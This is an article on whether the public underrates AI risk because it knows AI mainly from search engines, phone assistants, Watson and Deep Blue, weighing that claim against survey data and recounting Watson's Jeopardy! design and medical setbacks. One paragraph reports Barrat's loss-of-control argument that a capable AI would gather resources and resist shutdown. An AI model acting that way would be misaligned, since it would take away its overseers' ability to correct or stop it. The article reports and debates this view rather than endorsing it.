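# Public Awareness of AI Risk and the View That AI Is Only Search Engines, Phones and Game-Playing Systems

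## The claim that people know AI only through everyday products

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do things for which people need intelligence, such as recognising speech, translating or making decisions. For decades, a small number of scientists and writers have warned that such systems could become powerful enough to threaten humanity. For most of that time, the public seemed to take little notice. Those giving the warnings repeatedly suggested that this was because people know AI only through everyday products such as search engines and phone assistants, and through famous game-playing machines such as Watson, the IBM computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. On this account, people do not fear AI because the systems they know do not frighten them.

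### James Barrat's explanations

James Barrat, an American documentary filmmaker, gave several versions of this explanation. He came to the subject in 2000, when he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Kurzweil and Brooks were relaxed about sharing the planet with intelligent machines, but Clarke thought the machines would end up in charge. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), Barrat argued Clarke's side for readers with no technical background. He reminded them early on that they already owned some AI, "in your computer, appliances, smart phone, and car", and that there was more of it in Watson. He then turned to the projects that worried him, whose makers hoped to reach human-level intelligence, some of them within little more than a decade.

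Barrat gave different reasons in different interviews for why such readers were not already worried. In November 2013 he told the book blog Science Book a Day that the public had "only been fed the good news" and felt duped. In 2017, in Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat*, he said AI was in its "honeymoon phase", "when its creators shower us with useful and interesting products". He also thought films about rogue machines had "inoculated us from real concern" because the humans always win.

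These answers conflict slightly. People who have heard only good news about AI need to hear about the risks, but people who have watched many films about murderous robots have often heard about them as entertainment, and may take a serious warning as more fiction.

Barrat's remaining reasons had more to do with experts than with the public. In *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, Smithsonian magazine asked him why nobody had done more about the danger. He answered that some experts thought human-level AI too far off to worry about, and that many developers won contracts from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and did not want to raise matters they considered political. He also cited normalcy bias, a tendency to under-react to disasters. Miller (2013), in *Artificial intelligence*, a column for The Washington Post, explained how Barrat applied the idea. In dozens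 of conversations, Barrat had found that people in the field all knew of the risk but spent no time on it, and he guessed they were assuming that what had never happened probably never would. His guess was about experts, so explaining the public's lack of concern would require separate evidence.

He was right that many experts told journalists the danger was distant. Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, said in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* that the field was "a long way away" from building anything that should concern readers. Barrat had listed Vicarious among the companies for which human-level AI was the top priority. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes similar press pieces, including one about Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, and who was dismissive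 of talk of extinction. A newspaper reader of those years could have concluded that there was nothing to fear by believing the experts, without thinking about phone assistants at all.

### Other writers who named the same products

Other people writing about the dangers of AI used the same few examples. Marcus (2013), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat to Humans?*, began with self-driving cars, Siri (the assistant on Apple's phones) and Watson, which IBM had just started using to train medical students. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in The Independent. They described the *Jeopardy!* win, Siri and its rivals Google Now and Cortana as "merely symptoms of an IT arms race", and expected later achievements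 to dwarf them.

Hawking and his co-authors offered these products as evidence of how fast AI was moving, but readers may not be impressed by them. According to Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, the journalist Andrew Leonard, writing in Salon, took issue with the cars, the assistants and Watson, and thought the warning notable only because it came from Hawking. One sceptical columnist doesn't represent the public, but his reply shows how a warning that relies on products such as Siri can lead to an argument about those products.

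In *The AI Revolution* (2015), the blogger Tim Urban gave three reasons why people find the term AI confusing. Films make it sound fictional, it covers everything from a phone's calculator to self-driving cars to a future system that might change the world, and people use AI all the time without noticing. The last reason is a problem for the idea that everyday products explain how people see AI, because a search engine can hardly shape someone's picture of AI if they don't know it uses AI.

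*AI Is Already Here, For Good Or Bad*, the Computer History Museum's essay on the writer Pamela McCorduck, perhaps states the idea most plainly: "We think of AI in terms of personal gadgets". Its first example is a better search engine. But the passage is hopeful, and comes with the suggestion that a far more intelligent machine might make better decisions for human welfare than people do. So a person can believe that the public has too narrow a view of AI without believing that the public should fear it.

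Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, gave a rival account in *Not Built to Think About AI* (2011), blaming fiction rather than products. His argument rests on the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. He cites a 1978 experiment in which people thought that accidents killed about as many as disease did, because accidents are vivid and come to mind first. Disease in fact killed sixteen times as many. Muehlhauser reasoned that people would draw their examples of superhuman AI from films and novels, since every one they had encountered was fictional. Surveys can settle whether people who hear "AI" are more likely to think of the Terminator, as his account holds, or of their phones, as the other account does.

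### Narrow AI and advanced AI

The claim that people know AI only through everyday products is a complaint that people have the wrong kind of AI in mind. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task. A chess program, for example, can beat every human alive but do nothing else. Advanced AI matches or exceeds skilled people across most mental tasks, and the term includes systems that nobody has built yet. One example is the machine that Barrat imagined for Science Book a Day, a thousand of which could work around the clock on cancer research, climate modelling or weapons development. He and many others call the human-level kind "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, and anything beyond it "superintelligence".

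A narrow AI system can be highly skilled. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a scale by Morris and colleagues that rates skill and breadth separately. The scale classes Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Watson as narrow systems at the "competent" level, which means they are at least as good as the median skilled adult. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, are also classed as narrow, but they reach the 99th percentile.

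In *Our Final Invention*, Scientific American's review of Barrat's book, a researcher who had studied the opinions of AGI specialists gave chess and web search as examples of narrow AI and said narrow AI is "not the big transformative concern". People who consider their search engine harmless therefore agree on that point with those who warn about AI. They may be wrong, however, if they assume that all other AI is like the search engine. Those who warn about AI risked a similar mistake when they cited Siri as a sign of what was coming. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, wrote that most advances in narrow AI would probably be dead ends for general intelligence.

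Researchers who think advanced AI is dangerous worry about misuse, in which people or states use AI to do harm, and about loss of control, in which AI systems do harm by acting against the wishes of the people responsible for them. There is already evidence on misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes state-associated groups that use AI in cyber operations, and companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The argument about loss of control is more theoretical. A system with almost any goal would be more likely to achieve it with more resources, and would almost certainly fail if someone switched it off. Barrat therefore expects a capable enough system to gather resources and resist shutdown without hating anyone.

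Many people disagreed with that argument when Barrat made it. The reviewer in Scientific American admitted that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of an AI takeover. Even Muehlhauser, who took the danger very seriously, pointed out that most AI systems in 2015 pursued no goals. As far as he could tell, Siri followed a long list of rules.

### The claim in four steps

Barrat never laid the explanation from products out in one place. Assembled from what he and the others wrote, it has four steps:

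1. People's picture of AI comes from everyday products and game-playing machines.
2. That picture makes AI look harmless.
3. People therefore do not treat advanced AI as a security threat.
4. Telling people more about advanced AI would change this.

A security threat, in this sense, is a danger that people consider grave enough to take priority over other problems and justify exceptional measures. Barrat described AI in roughly these terms. *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention* (Danaylov, 2013) records him likening AI to ballistic missiles rather than video games. He proposed a body something like the International Atomic Energy Agency when speaking to Smithsonian magazine, and by 2017 he was telling Mountain Beltway that AI was coming faster than any other risk, including climate change, and with more devastating potential consequences.

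Any of the steps can fail while the others hold. People might picture robots from films and feel calm. They might picture a search engine and feel uneasy because it collects what they type. Barrat's own example of AI already doing harm was the US National Security Agency's mining of phone records and emails. The idea that products make AI look harmless has some theoretical support. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) proposes that favourable views of AI typically concern specific applications, such as those in healthcare or education, while unfavourable views concern lost jobs, bias and systems at odds with human values. This proposal leaves open whether using a product changes anyone's mind about AI in general.

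The "therefore" in the third step is also doubtful. People could be just as calm because experts have reassured them or because they believe the danger is far off.

The people giving the warnings hope that informing the public will lead to action. Barrat told Mountain Beltway that if enough people were informed, they would force businesses to develop AI with safety in mind and vote for measures to match. Miller wanted a presidential commission to start a national debate. For this to work, information has to make people worry, and the worry has to last until they vote or spend money.

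### Awareness, recognition, concern and priority

Much of the confusion about whether the public "takes AI seriously" comes from conflating four things that a survey can measure: awareness, recognition, concern and priority. Suppose a bus driver answers a survey. She has heard of AI, and has heard that some scientists think it could get out of hand (awareness). She knows that the map on her phone and the spam filter in her email use AI (recognition). When asked whether AI may become dangerous, she sincerely says yes (concern). But when asked to name the most important problems facing the country, she says rents, hospital bills and crime, and doesn't think of AI. It is not a priority for her, meaning that she doesn't rank it among the most important problems when others compete with it.

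A newspaper could quote the driver accurately under the headline that Americans fear AI or under the headline that they do not care about it. The claim about products starts from the premise that people know the products contain AI, and concludes that they give AI low priority. A poll in which most people say they are worried does not refute the claim, because worried people may still rank AI far below other concerns. Low priority does not prove the claim either, because it can have causes unrelated to AI products, as when the driver puts rents first because her rent went up.

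### What has changed since 2013

The claim dates from about 2013, when human-level AI was "essentially never in the news", according to the reviewer in Scientific American, and the most famous AI in the world could not "play chess or drive a car", according to Communications of the ACM. The everyday AI product of 2026 is a chatbot, which runs on what Bengio and colleagues call general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. In February 2026 they put the number of people using the leading systems every week at 700 million or more. Someone who knows AI only from products may now know that it can write computer code and answer expert-level science questions, so it is much less obvious that such a person would see AI as harmless.

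People who make the claim have updated it. In *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of his 2025 book *The Intelligence Explosion*, Barrat calls the AI of the time "just a preview" of larger risks. Next Big Idea Club's *The Intelligence Explosion* introduced the book with a new version of the honeymoon idea, saying "we're in the fun stage", in which AI writes people's emails and makes birthday cards with a cat in a monocle.

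Barrat's reception has changed too. In May 2026 the public broadcaster WXXI, in *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming*, said that many people had dismissed his warnings in 2014 but that his predictions now "feel increasingly plausible". Public opinion also moved sharply that year, so anyone who repeats the claim today first needs to check whether the public is still as unconcerned as the claim assumes.

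## What people think of when they hear "AI"

When Americans hear "AI" today, they are much more likely to think of a chatbot than of a search engine or a phone assistant. Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults to say in a few words what type of AI came to mind first. It ran the survey in February and sorted the answers into categories, including these:

| First type of AI that came to mind | Share of US adults |
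|---|---|
| Chatbots | 29% |
| Robots and science fiction | 8% |
| Images and videos | 7% |
| Generative AI and large language models | 6% |
| The internet and technology generally | 4% |
| Negative views of AI | 4% |
| Search engines | 3% |
| Virtual assistants | 2% |
| Social media | 2% |
| Driverless cars | under 0.5% |

Generative AI produces text, images or other material on request, and large language models are the systems behind chatbots. Among the other categories in *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), "chatbots" includes brand names, "robots and science fiction" includes films such as *The Terminator*, and "the internet and technology generally" includes computers and phones.

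Search engines and virtual assistants together make up 5% of the answers, or 9% if the general technology answers count too. Games have no category, so anyone who thought of Watson or a chess computer is presumably among the 16% whose answers went under "other". The first step of the claim is that people's picture of AI comes from everyday products and game-playing machines. Given these answers, that holds in 2026 only if chatbots count as everyday products. They arguably do, since 49% of the adults surveyed use one, but they are not the products that Barrat and the others named.

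Some people may still think of a chatbot as a better search engine. Pew Research Center found that 86% of chatbot users search for information with them, the most common use in the survey. Search engines have also become more like chatbots, and 60% of adults read the AI summaries that now appear above search results. A person who answered "search engines" may have been thinking of those summaries.

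In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. One respondent said it was as "if google pretended to be a human". They recruited participants through the crowdsourcing site Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, grouped the 11,790 usable answers with clustering software, then refined the groups by hand until they had 20. The most common metaphors compared AI to a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each).

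Comparisons with search engines and computers became less common over those months, while comparisons with robots, assistants, teachers and friends became more common. Cheng and colleagues also measured how human-like the metaphors were, using a language model to judge whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. Their 9% figure covers metaphors for how AI works, while Pew's 3% covers the first example that comes to mind, so the two can't be read as a trend. But the search engine was clearly one of several common pictures of AI in 2023.

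Americans also heard much more about AI in these years. In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, 26% said they had heard or read "a lot" about AI. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share rose to 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in 2026. Until 2026, Pew began the question by describing AI as a technology that learns human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures. The 2026 question left out that description, so the last figure is not strictly comparable, but almost all of the rise came earlier. The share who had heard nothing at all fell from 15% to 3%.

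### What Americans counted as AI in 2018

Pew did not ask its "first type of AI" question before 2026, so we can't use it to learn what Americans pictured when Barrat was writing. The closest substitute is a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans that asked a different question, reported in Zhang and Dafoe's *General attitudes toward AI* (2019). Each respondent was randomly given one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and asked which of ten technologies they thought used it. Zhang and Dafoe did not define the terms, because they wanted to know what people already understood by them. All ten technologies used AI or machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data.

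Of the people given the term "AI", 64% ticked social robots, 63% virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa, 56% driverless cars, 55% smart speakers and 54% drones that fly without a human controller. Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, and the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon were each ticked by fewer than half.

These results fit poorly with the claim about products. Most respondents did not count search engines, one of its main examples, as AI. Nearly two-thirds did recognise phone assistants as AI, which is more consistent with the claim, but majorities also ticked driverless cars, drones and social robots on the same list.

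### Why people leave search engines out

Zhang and Dafoe considered three explanations for the low numbers. One is the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a technique AI once it works and is common. McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* (2004) that once a machine can do something, people no longer take it as evidence of intelligence. The field then gets little credit for its successes, and AI researchers are left with the problems they have not yet solved. Brooks similarly complained in 2002 that people dismiss a system as "just computation" once they understand it. For example, researchers once treated reading printed text as a central problem of AI, and now scanners do it routinely.

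Some philosophers reply that people may be right to reclassify these things. Perhaps reading printed text never needed intelligence, and people learned this by building a machine to do it. Either way, if the AI effect is at work, survey respondents leave out Google Search because they have used it for years.

Another explanation is that many people may never have learned that search engines and film recommendations use AI. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2017 poll in which nearly half of Americans said they were unfamiliar with AI, and a British survey in which only 9% of respondents had heard of machine learning.

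The last possible explanation is that some respondents hurried through the list without considering each item. There is good evidence for this, because only 62% of those asked about "robotics" ticked "social robots" and only 68% ticked "industrial robots", although both items contain the word "robots". In *Appendix C* of the same report, Zhang and Dafoe found that people whose completion times were far from the median of 13 minutes ticked fewer items, as one would expect if they were rushing or had become distracted.

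Inattention probably lowered all the figures, including the one for Google Search, but it does not easily explain the gap between the items. The same people saw both virtual assistants and Google Search, and many more of them ticked virtual assistants.

A larger survey helps separate the other two explanations. For *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, Pew Research Center asked 11,004 US adults six multiple-choice questions in December 2022. Each question offered four products or features, only one of which used AI, and a "not sure" option. Respondents did best on fitness trackers (68% correct) and worst on email services that filter spam (51%). They did better on product recommendations (64%) than the 2018 respondents had. The four years between the surveys may explain the improvement, but picking one item out of four is also easier than judging each item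 on a long list.

The heaviest internet users did best, though they should have done worst if familiarity were the main reason people stop counting things as AI. Among people who were online almost constantly, 38% got all six questions right, compared with 6% of those who went online about once a day or less. Education also made a large difference. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% got everything right, compared with 14% of those with no more than a high school diploma. Some of the heavy users' advantage may come from age or schooling, but the pattern still looks much more like ignorance than like the AI effect. The best evidence here for the AI effect is that the spam filter came last, since it is probably the feature that people take most for granted.

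The AI effect also does not easily explain why people saw Siri as AI, since it was seven years old in 2018 and already commonplace. The five items that majorities ticked in that year's survey can all talk or move by themselves: assistants and smart speakers talk, cars and drones move, and social robots may do both. Search, translation, photo tagging and recommendations work out of sight. People may find it easier to see AI in a machine that behaves a little like a person, though Zhang and Dafoe did not test this.

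### Gallup's 64%

The most widely quoted figures on this subject come from a survey of nearly 4,000 US adults that the polling company Gallup ran in late 2024 with Telescope, an organisation that promotes responsible technology. Gallup published the results in January 2025. The headline finding was that 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features in the past week. News outlets reported a second figure, 64%, with opposite meanings. According to Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* (2025), 64% of Americans "reported having used" such products. According to Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025), nearly two-thirds did not realise they were using them.

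Axios is right. The survey first asked people whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days. Maese reports in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* that 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% were not sure. The 64% combines those who said no with those who were not sure. Gallup's press release (2025) uses the figure in the same sense, describing almost two-thirds of Americans as "unaware".

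The 99% comes from a later question, which listed six kinds of product: virtual assistants, navigation apps, weather forecasts, social media, streaming services and online shopping. Most people (83%) had used at least four of them. Half of those who had just said they had not used AI had used five or six. Maese found that 35% of this group had spoken that week to a virtual assistant, the product most obviously associated with AI.

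The 99% figure depends on Gallup's decision to count every weather app, streaming service and shopping site as a product with AI features. A respondent who checks the forecast and says she has not used AI may not know how forecasts work, or she may have a narrower idea of what AI is. Six years after Zhang and Dafoe's survey, most Americans were using these products every week without connecting them with AI.

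### Outside the United States

People in other countries gave similar answers before chatbots became common. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. When asked to describe AI, respondents in every country often mentioned computers or robots that think for themselves, learn or do human tasks. One Australian could think only of chess programs, but added that there were surely other uses.

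The same survey asked people where they had learned about AI. Social media came first, at 45%, followed by television reports (42%) and films or television shows (40%). Only 13% mentioned their own experience of products that use AI. This is about as direct a test of the claim's first step as anyone has made, and the result is evidence against it. The 13% figure may be somewhat too low, because people who do not know that a product uses AI cannot report having learned from it, but those people have not consciously learned anything about AI from the product either.

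South Korea comes closest to fitting the claim. When Kelley and colleagues asked people in eight countries what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, 19% of South Koreans gave answers about usefulness, the highest share in any country. They often mentioned AI assistants and home automation, and one described checking the gas and the contents of the fridge by phone. Only 14% gave worried answers, compared with 30% in the United States. But South Koreans were also the most likely to describe AI as futuristic, at 38%, so they were not thinking only of gadgets they already owned. Their low level of worry is also hard to attribute to thinking of AI as gadgets, since even fewer respondents in India (9%) and Nigeria (11%) gave worried answers, and more expressed excitement. The Indian and Nigerian samples came from online panels that lean towards city dwellers, and Indian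 panels have a reputation for giving agreeable answers.

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal reported on a survey of 1,078 people in Britain, 85% of whom had heard of AI. They asked respondents how they would describe AI to a friend, and 622 answered. Of the answers, 42% referred to computers that do something like thinking, learning or making decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. These results give only weak support to Muehlhauser's theory that people get their examples of AI from fiction. Only 14 of the 622 mentioned fiction, and two named *The Terminator*, though others may have got the idea of robots from films without saying so.

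Cave and colleagues then showed respondents eight short predictions about AI and asked which they had heard before. Of the respondents, 53% had heard that AI would make daily life easier, and 44% had heard that computers might become more powerful than people. In 2019, a large minority of the British public had therefore already heard the idea that Barrat wanted to spread.

Chatbot use has since grown in Britain, as it has in America. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports a survey from early 2024 in which 57% of people who had heard of AI had used a virtual assistant in the past month, but only 35% had used a chatbot. By the winter of 2025–26, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) found the two about level, with 56% of adults having used AI that answers queries with human-like text or speech in the previous three months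 and 54% having used an AI assistant. The later survey covered a longer period, so the growth in chatbot use is somewhat smaller than it looks.

In both surveys, 97% of respondents had heard of AI, but Fenton and colleagues found that only 17% thought they could explain it in detail. When researchers asked about feelings instead of technology in the British government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, people commonly chose words such as "scary", "worry" and "unsure".

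### What people expect AI to become

A person's first thought on hearing "AI" may be very different from what they expect AI to do eventually. Zhang and Dafoe also asked their respondents about the future, and the answers are hard to reconcile with a public that thinks only of gadgets. The chapter *High-level machine intelligence* reports how likely respondents thought it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. The median respondent said 54% within 10 years (by 2028), 70% within 20 years and 88% within 50 years.

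AI researchers were much more cautious than the public. In a 2016 survey, they estimated a 50% chance that machines would be better than all humans at all tasks by 2061. The public had answered a less strict question, and when Zhang and Dafoe combined those answers by the same method, they got a 50% chance by 2026. They doubted that the difference between the questions could explain the 35-year gap. In a 2017 pilot study, they had asked a different group of Americans about AI with the intelligence of an average person, and the median answer was a 44% chance that it would exist within ten years.

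An answer close to 50% can also mean "no idea", and some respondents probably meant that, although they did raise their estimates for later dates, as people with a real expectation would. People may also expect something when a survey describes it without having thought of it unprompted. The survey shows that people found advanced AI believable, but not whether they had otherwise thought about it that year.

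The same people ranked AI low among global risks. At the start of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked each respondent about five of 15 possible global risks, defined as events that could seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Respondents estimated how likely each was within ten years and how severe its impact would be. On average, they gave harmful consequences of AI a likelihood of 45%, level with synthetic biology at the bottom of the list. Natural disasters came top with 69%, just ahead of cyber attacks. AI scored 2.29 for impact, between "moderate" and "severe", and only a failure to address climate change scored lower. Taken literally, the answers would mean that people expected about eight of the 15 catastrophes to happen within a decade, so the order of the risks is more informative than the percentages.

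The median respondent thought it slightly more likely than not that machines would outdo people at nearly every job within ten years, but the average respondent put AI near the bottom of a list of dangers for the same period. Zhang and Dafoe suggest two explanations, neither of which requires people to have confused AI with phones. Americans may not have considered AI a serious global risk, or they may have expected the harm to come some time after the machines. The second explanation has some support, because a third of respondents expected such machines to be bad for humanity in the long run.

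Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, found that 44% of Americans did not know that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence. Only 23% thought that trying to build it was a good idea. The poll came out in May 2024, and Americans have heard a good deal more about AI since then, so the 44% is not a current figure.

In the same poll, 55% expected an AI as smart as a human by the end of the 2030s, almost the same as the 56% a year earlier, and 28% believed one already existed. Some of that 28% may have overrated the chatbots of the time or had only a vague idea of what they could do. Respondents tended to think AI was best at maths and worst at sounding sympathetic, which Dupont and colleagues call almost the opposite of the truth about the chatbots of 2024. Only 32% were confident they could explain how modern AI models work. Public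 First, the research company that ran the poll, got nearly the same result in Britain, 31%.

These respondents seem to have pictured AI as a very powerful version of an ordinary computer. Current AI is not like that, so Barrat and the others were partly right. But most of these respondents still expected machines to match human intelligence within about 15 years. More of them did not know that particular companies had set out to surpass it.

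## Chess, Jeopardy! and Go: how game-playing machines shaped the image of AI

Between 1997 and 2017, Deep Blue at chess, Watson at *Jeopardy!* and AlphaGo at Go did much to make AI famous, though few people today seem to think of games first when pollsters ask them about AI. The claim about products assumes that such game-playing machines made AI look harmless.

### Deep Blue

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Before the match started, The New York Times reported that pundits were calling it "another milestone in the inexorable advance of artificial intelligence". Fast and Horvitz (2016) quote this article in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, which studied 30 years of the newspaper's articles and identified the subject keywords most closely associated with AI in each five-year period. For 1995–99, these included chess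 and computer games, but also Mars and the Hubble telescope. A regular reader could easily have connected AI with contests and space probes rather than with anything in their own home.

Kasparov's defeat shocked people, according to The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?*, but it is hard to say what they concluded. Chess is an unusually tidy problem. Murray Campbell, who joined IBM in 1989 to help build Deep Blue, said in Eadicicco's interview *IBM Researcher* (2016) that in chess and Go everything you need to know is "right there in front of you". In real life, people have to act when information is missing or unreliable. Someone who understood this could reasonably have decided that Deep Blue threatened only chess players. Others may have stopped seeing chess as a test of intelligence once a machine could win, which would be an example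 of the AI effect.

IBM wanted another success like Deep Blue. In 2006 one of its scientists, David Ferrucci, proposed a machine that could play *Jeopardy!*, and he later led the project. His slides *Building Watson* (2010) list "Capture the Broader Imagination" among the project's aims, with "The Next Deep Blue" on the line below.

### How Watson answered a clue

On *Jeopardy!*, the host reads a clue, and the first of three contestants to buzz in answers in the form of a question, such as "What is Chicago?" A wrong answer costs money, so contestants have to decide within seconds whether they are sure enough to try. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains how the Watson system made that decision.

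Before the contest, the team loaded Watson with encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and literary works, and with related passages from the web. It had no internet connection during play. It then processed each clue in five steps:

1. It parsed the clue. Several programs analysed the grammar and looked for the word that indicates what type of thing the answer is. In a clue about a chess "maneuver" involving two pieces of the same colour, that word is "maneuver", and the answer is castling. About 12% of clues contain no such word.
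2. It generated candidate answers. Watson searched its stored text in many ways and extracted several hundred names and phrases. For about 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250. If the right answer was missing, the later steps could not bring it back.
3. It scored the evidence. A quick filter cut the list to about 100 candidates. Watson searched again for passages that mentioned each one alongside words from the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rated how well the evidence fitted.
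4. It estimated its confidence. Watson combined the scores into one estimate of how likely its best answer was to be right. The team had trained it on old questions with known answers, which determined how much weight each score received.
5. It decided whether to buzz. It pressed the buzzer only if its confidence was high enough, given the state of the game.

Watson relied most on the third step, in which several programs scored the possible answers. For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", Watson found a passage saying that Ford had pardoned Nixon on that date. A program that counted shared words gave Ford and Nixon almost identical scores, since the passage contains both names. Another program compared the grammar of the clue and the passage, and gave Nixon the higher score because he received the pardon. Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about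 a man who became a tax collector in 1594, Watson could rule out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and choose Cervantes.

Watson's confidence estimates mattered as much as its answers. Suppose a system has the right answer to 40 of 100 clues. If it answers all of them, it is right 40% of the time. If it answers only the 50 it is surest about, and its confidence scores are perfect, those 50 include all 40 right answers and it is right 80% of the time. With useless scores, it would stay at 40% however few it answered. By 2010, Watson was answering 70% of clues and getting about 85% of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, had answered 62% of clues on average and got 92% of those right, although he also had to beat his opponents to the buzzer.

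Watson played Jennings and another champion, Brad Rutter, in February 2011, and 15 million people watched, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, gives the final scores as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Some of the margin came from speed. When its confidence was high, Watson could press the buzzer within 10 milliseconds of the signal, which people can match only by guessing when the signal will come.

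### The "Toronto" answer

Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of the first game, in the Final Jeopardy round. The clue, in the category "U.S. Cities", described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second-largest after a battle of that war. Jennings and Rutter both wrote Chicago, but Watson's answer was "What is Toronto?????"

The error began with the parsing. The words "U.S. city" appeared only in the category name, not in the clue, and Watson gave category names little weight because, as Ferrucci told Markoff, the answers under headings like "U.S. Cities" are often countries, European cities or mayors. Toronto therefore remained a candidate, and some of the evidence probably made it look American, since several places in the United States are called Toronto and the Canadian city has a baseball team in the American League. Rashid (2011),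 in *IBM’s Watson Wins in ‘Jeopardy,’ Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*, reports that Chicago was Watson's second choice and that its confidence in Toronto was only about 30%.

In an ordinary round, a score that low would probably have kept Watson from buzzing, and nobody would have heard of the mistake. In Final Jeopardy, every contestant has to answer but can choose how much to bet. Watson had $36,681 and bet $947. Ferrucci was pleased with the small bet because the system had correctly estimated that its answer was probably wrong.

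*Jeopardy!* viewers saw Watson put Toronto in the United States. People on Twitter mocked the machine, and CTV News said that Watson "doesn't actually 'know' anything". TIME's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on 'Jeopardy!'?* joked that people could bring up the mistake when computers try to take over. The Conference Board describes two lessons from the contest, that AI is magic and that AI doesn't work, and thinks more people remember the first. People could learn either lesson without concluding that AI is dangerous.

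### Why quiz skill did not carry over

*Jeopardy!* suited Watson because most clues have a short factual answer, the answer was usually somewhere in the stored text, and there were thousands of old clues to train on. Ferrucci and his team also tested the software on TREC, a set of questions that researchers used to compare question-answering systems. In 2008 it answered more than 50% of *Jeopardy!* clues correctly, but only about 35% of the TREC questions. The team then spent a few weeks adding components designed for TREC and retraining the software's answer ranking on TREC questions, after which it answered more than 60% of them correctly. Engineers could therefore adapt the software to another kind of quiz if they had example questions with known answers.

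Medicine was much harder for Watson than *Jeopardy!* was. According to Lohr's *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (2021), Ferrucci had warned colleagues at IBM that Watson was engineered to find word patterns and predict answers to trivia, and that it might fail a reading test for seven-year-olds. Ten years later, in Axios' *Looking back at Watson's 2011 "Jeopardy!" win* (2021), he still said that Watson had been "making linguistic predictions", without any deep interpretation.

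Doctors need to interpret what they read. Mark Kris, who led the training of Watson at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, said that the information a doctor takes from an article "may not be the major point of the study" (BigDATAwire, 2021). A program that matches a question to the main content of a text tends to miss such information. Patients' records were another obstacle, because they are full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes.

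Unlike *Jeopardy!* clues, some medical questions also have no known answer to train on. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a STAT investigation available in Scientific American, describes a session its reporters attended, where three cancer specialists and five IBM engineers prepared Watson to advise on bladder cancer. The specialists had to decide what Watson should recommend when six rounds of chemotherapy had failed, and one pointed out that there was too little evidence to say.

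### What IBM told the public

IBM's advertising mostly left out Ferrucci's warning, which he told Lohr "wasn't the marketing message". The day after the win, the company announced that it was exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance and law. Over the next few years it suggested that Watson could help with everything from cancer to climate change, and ran television advertisements in which Watson chatted with the tennis player Serena Williams and the singer Bob Dylan. Ferrucci left IBM in 2012. Lohr writes that for many people, Watson became synonymous with AI.

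IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said medicine would be the company's "moon shot". Its best-known medical product, Watson for Oncology, recommended treatments for cancer patients. STAT found that the recommendations came entirely from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who told the system which treatments they preferred for which patients. The system did not learn from whether patients lived or died. An IBM salesperson, however, said it could find "even new approaches" by going through huge amounts of data.

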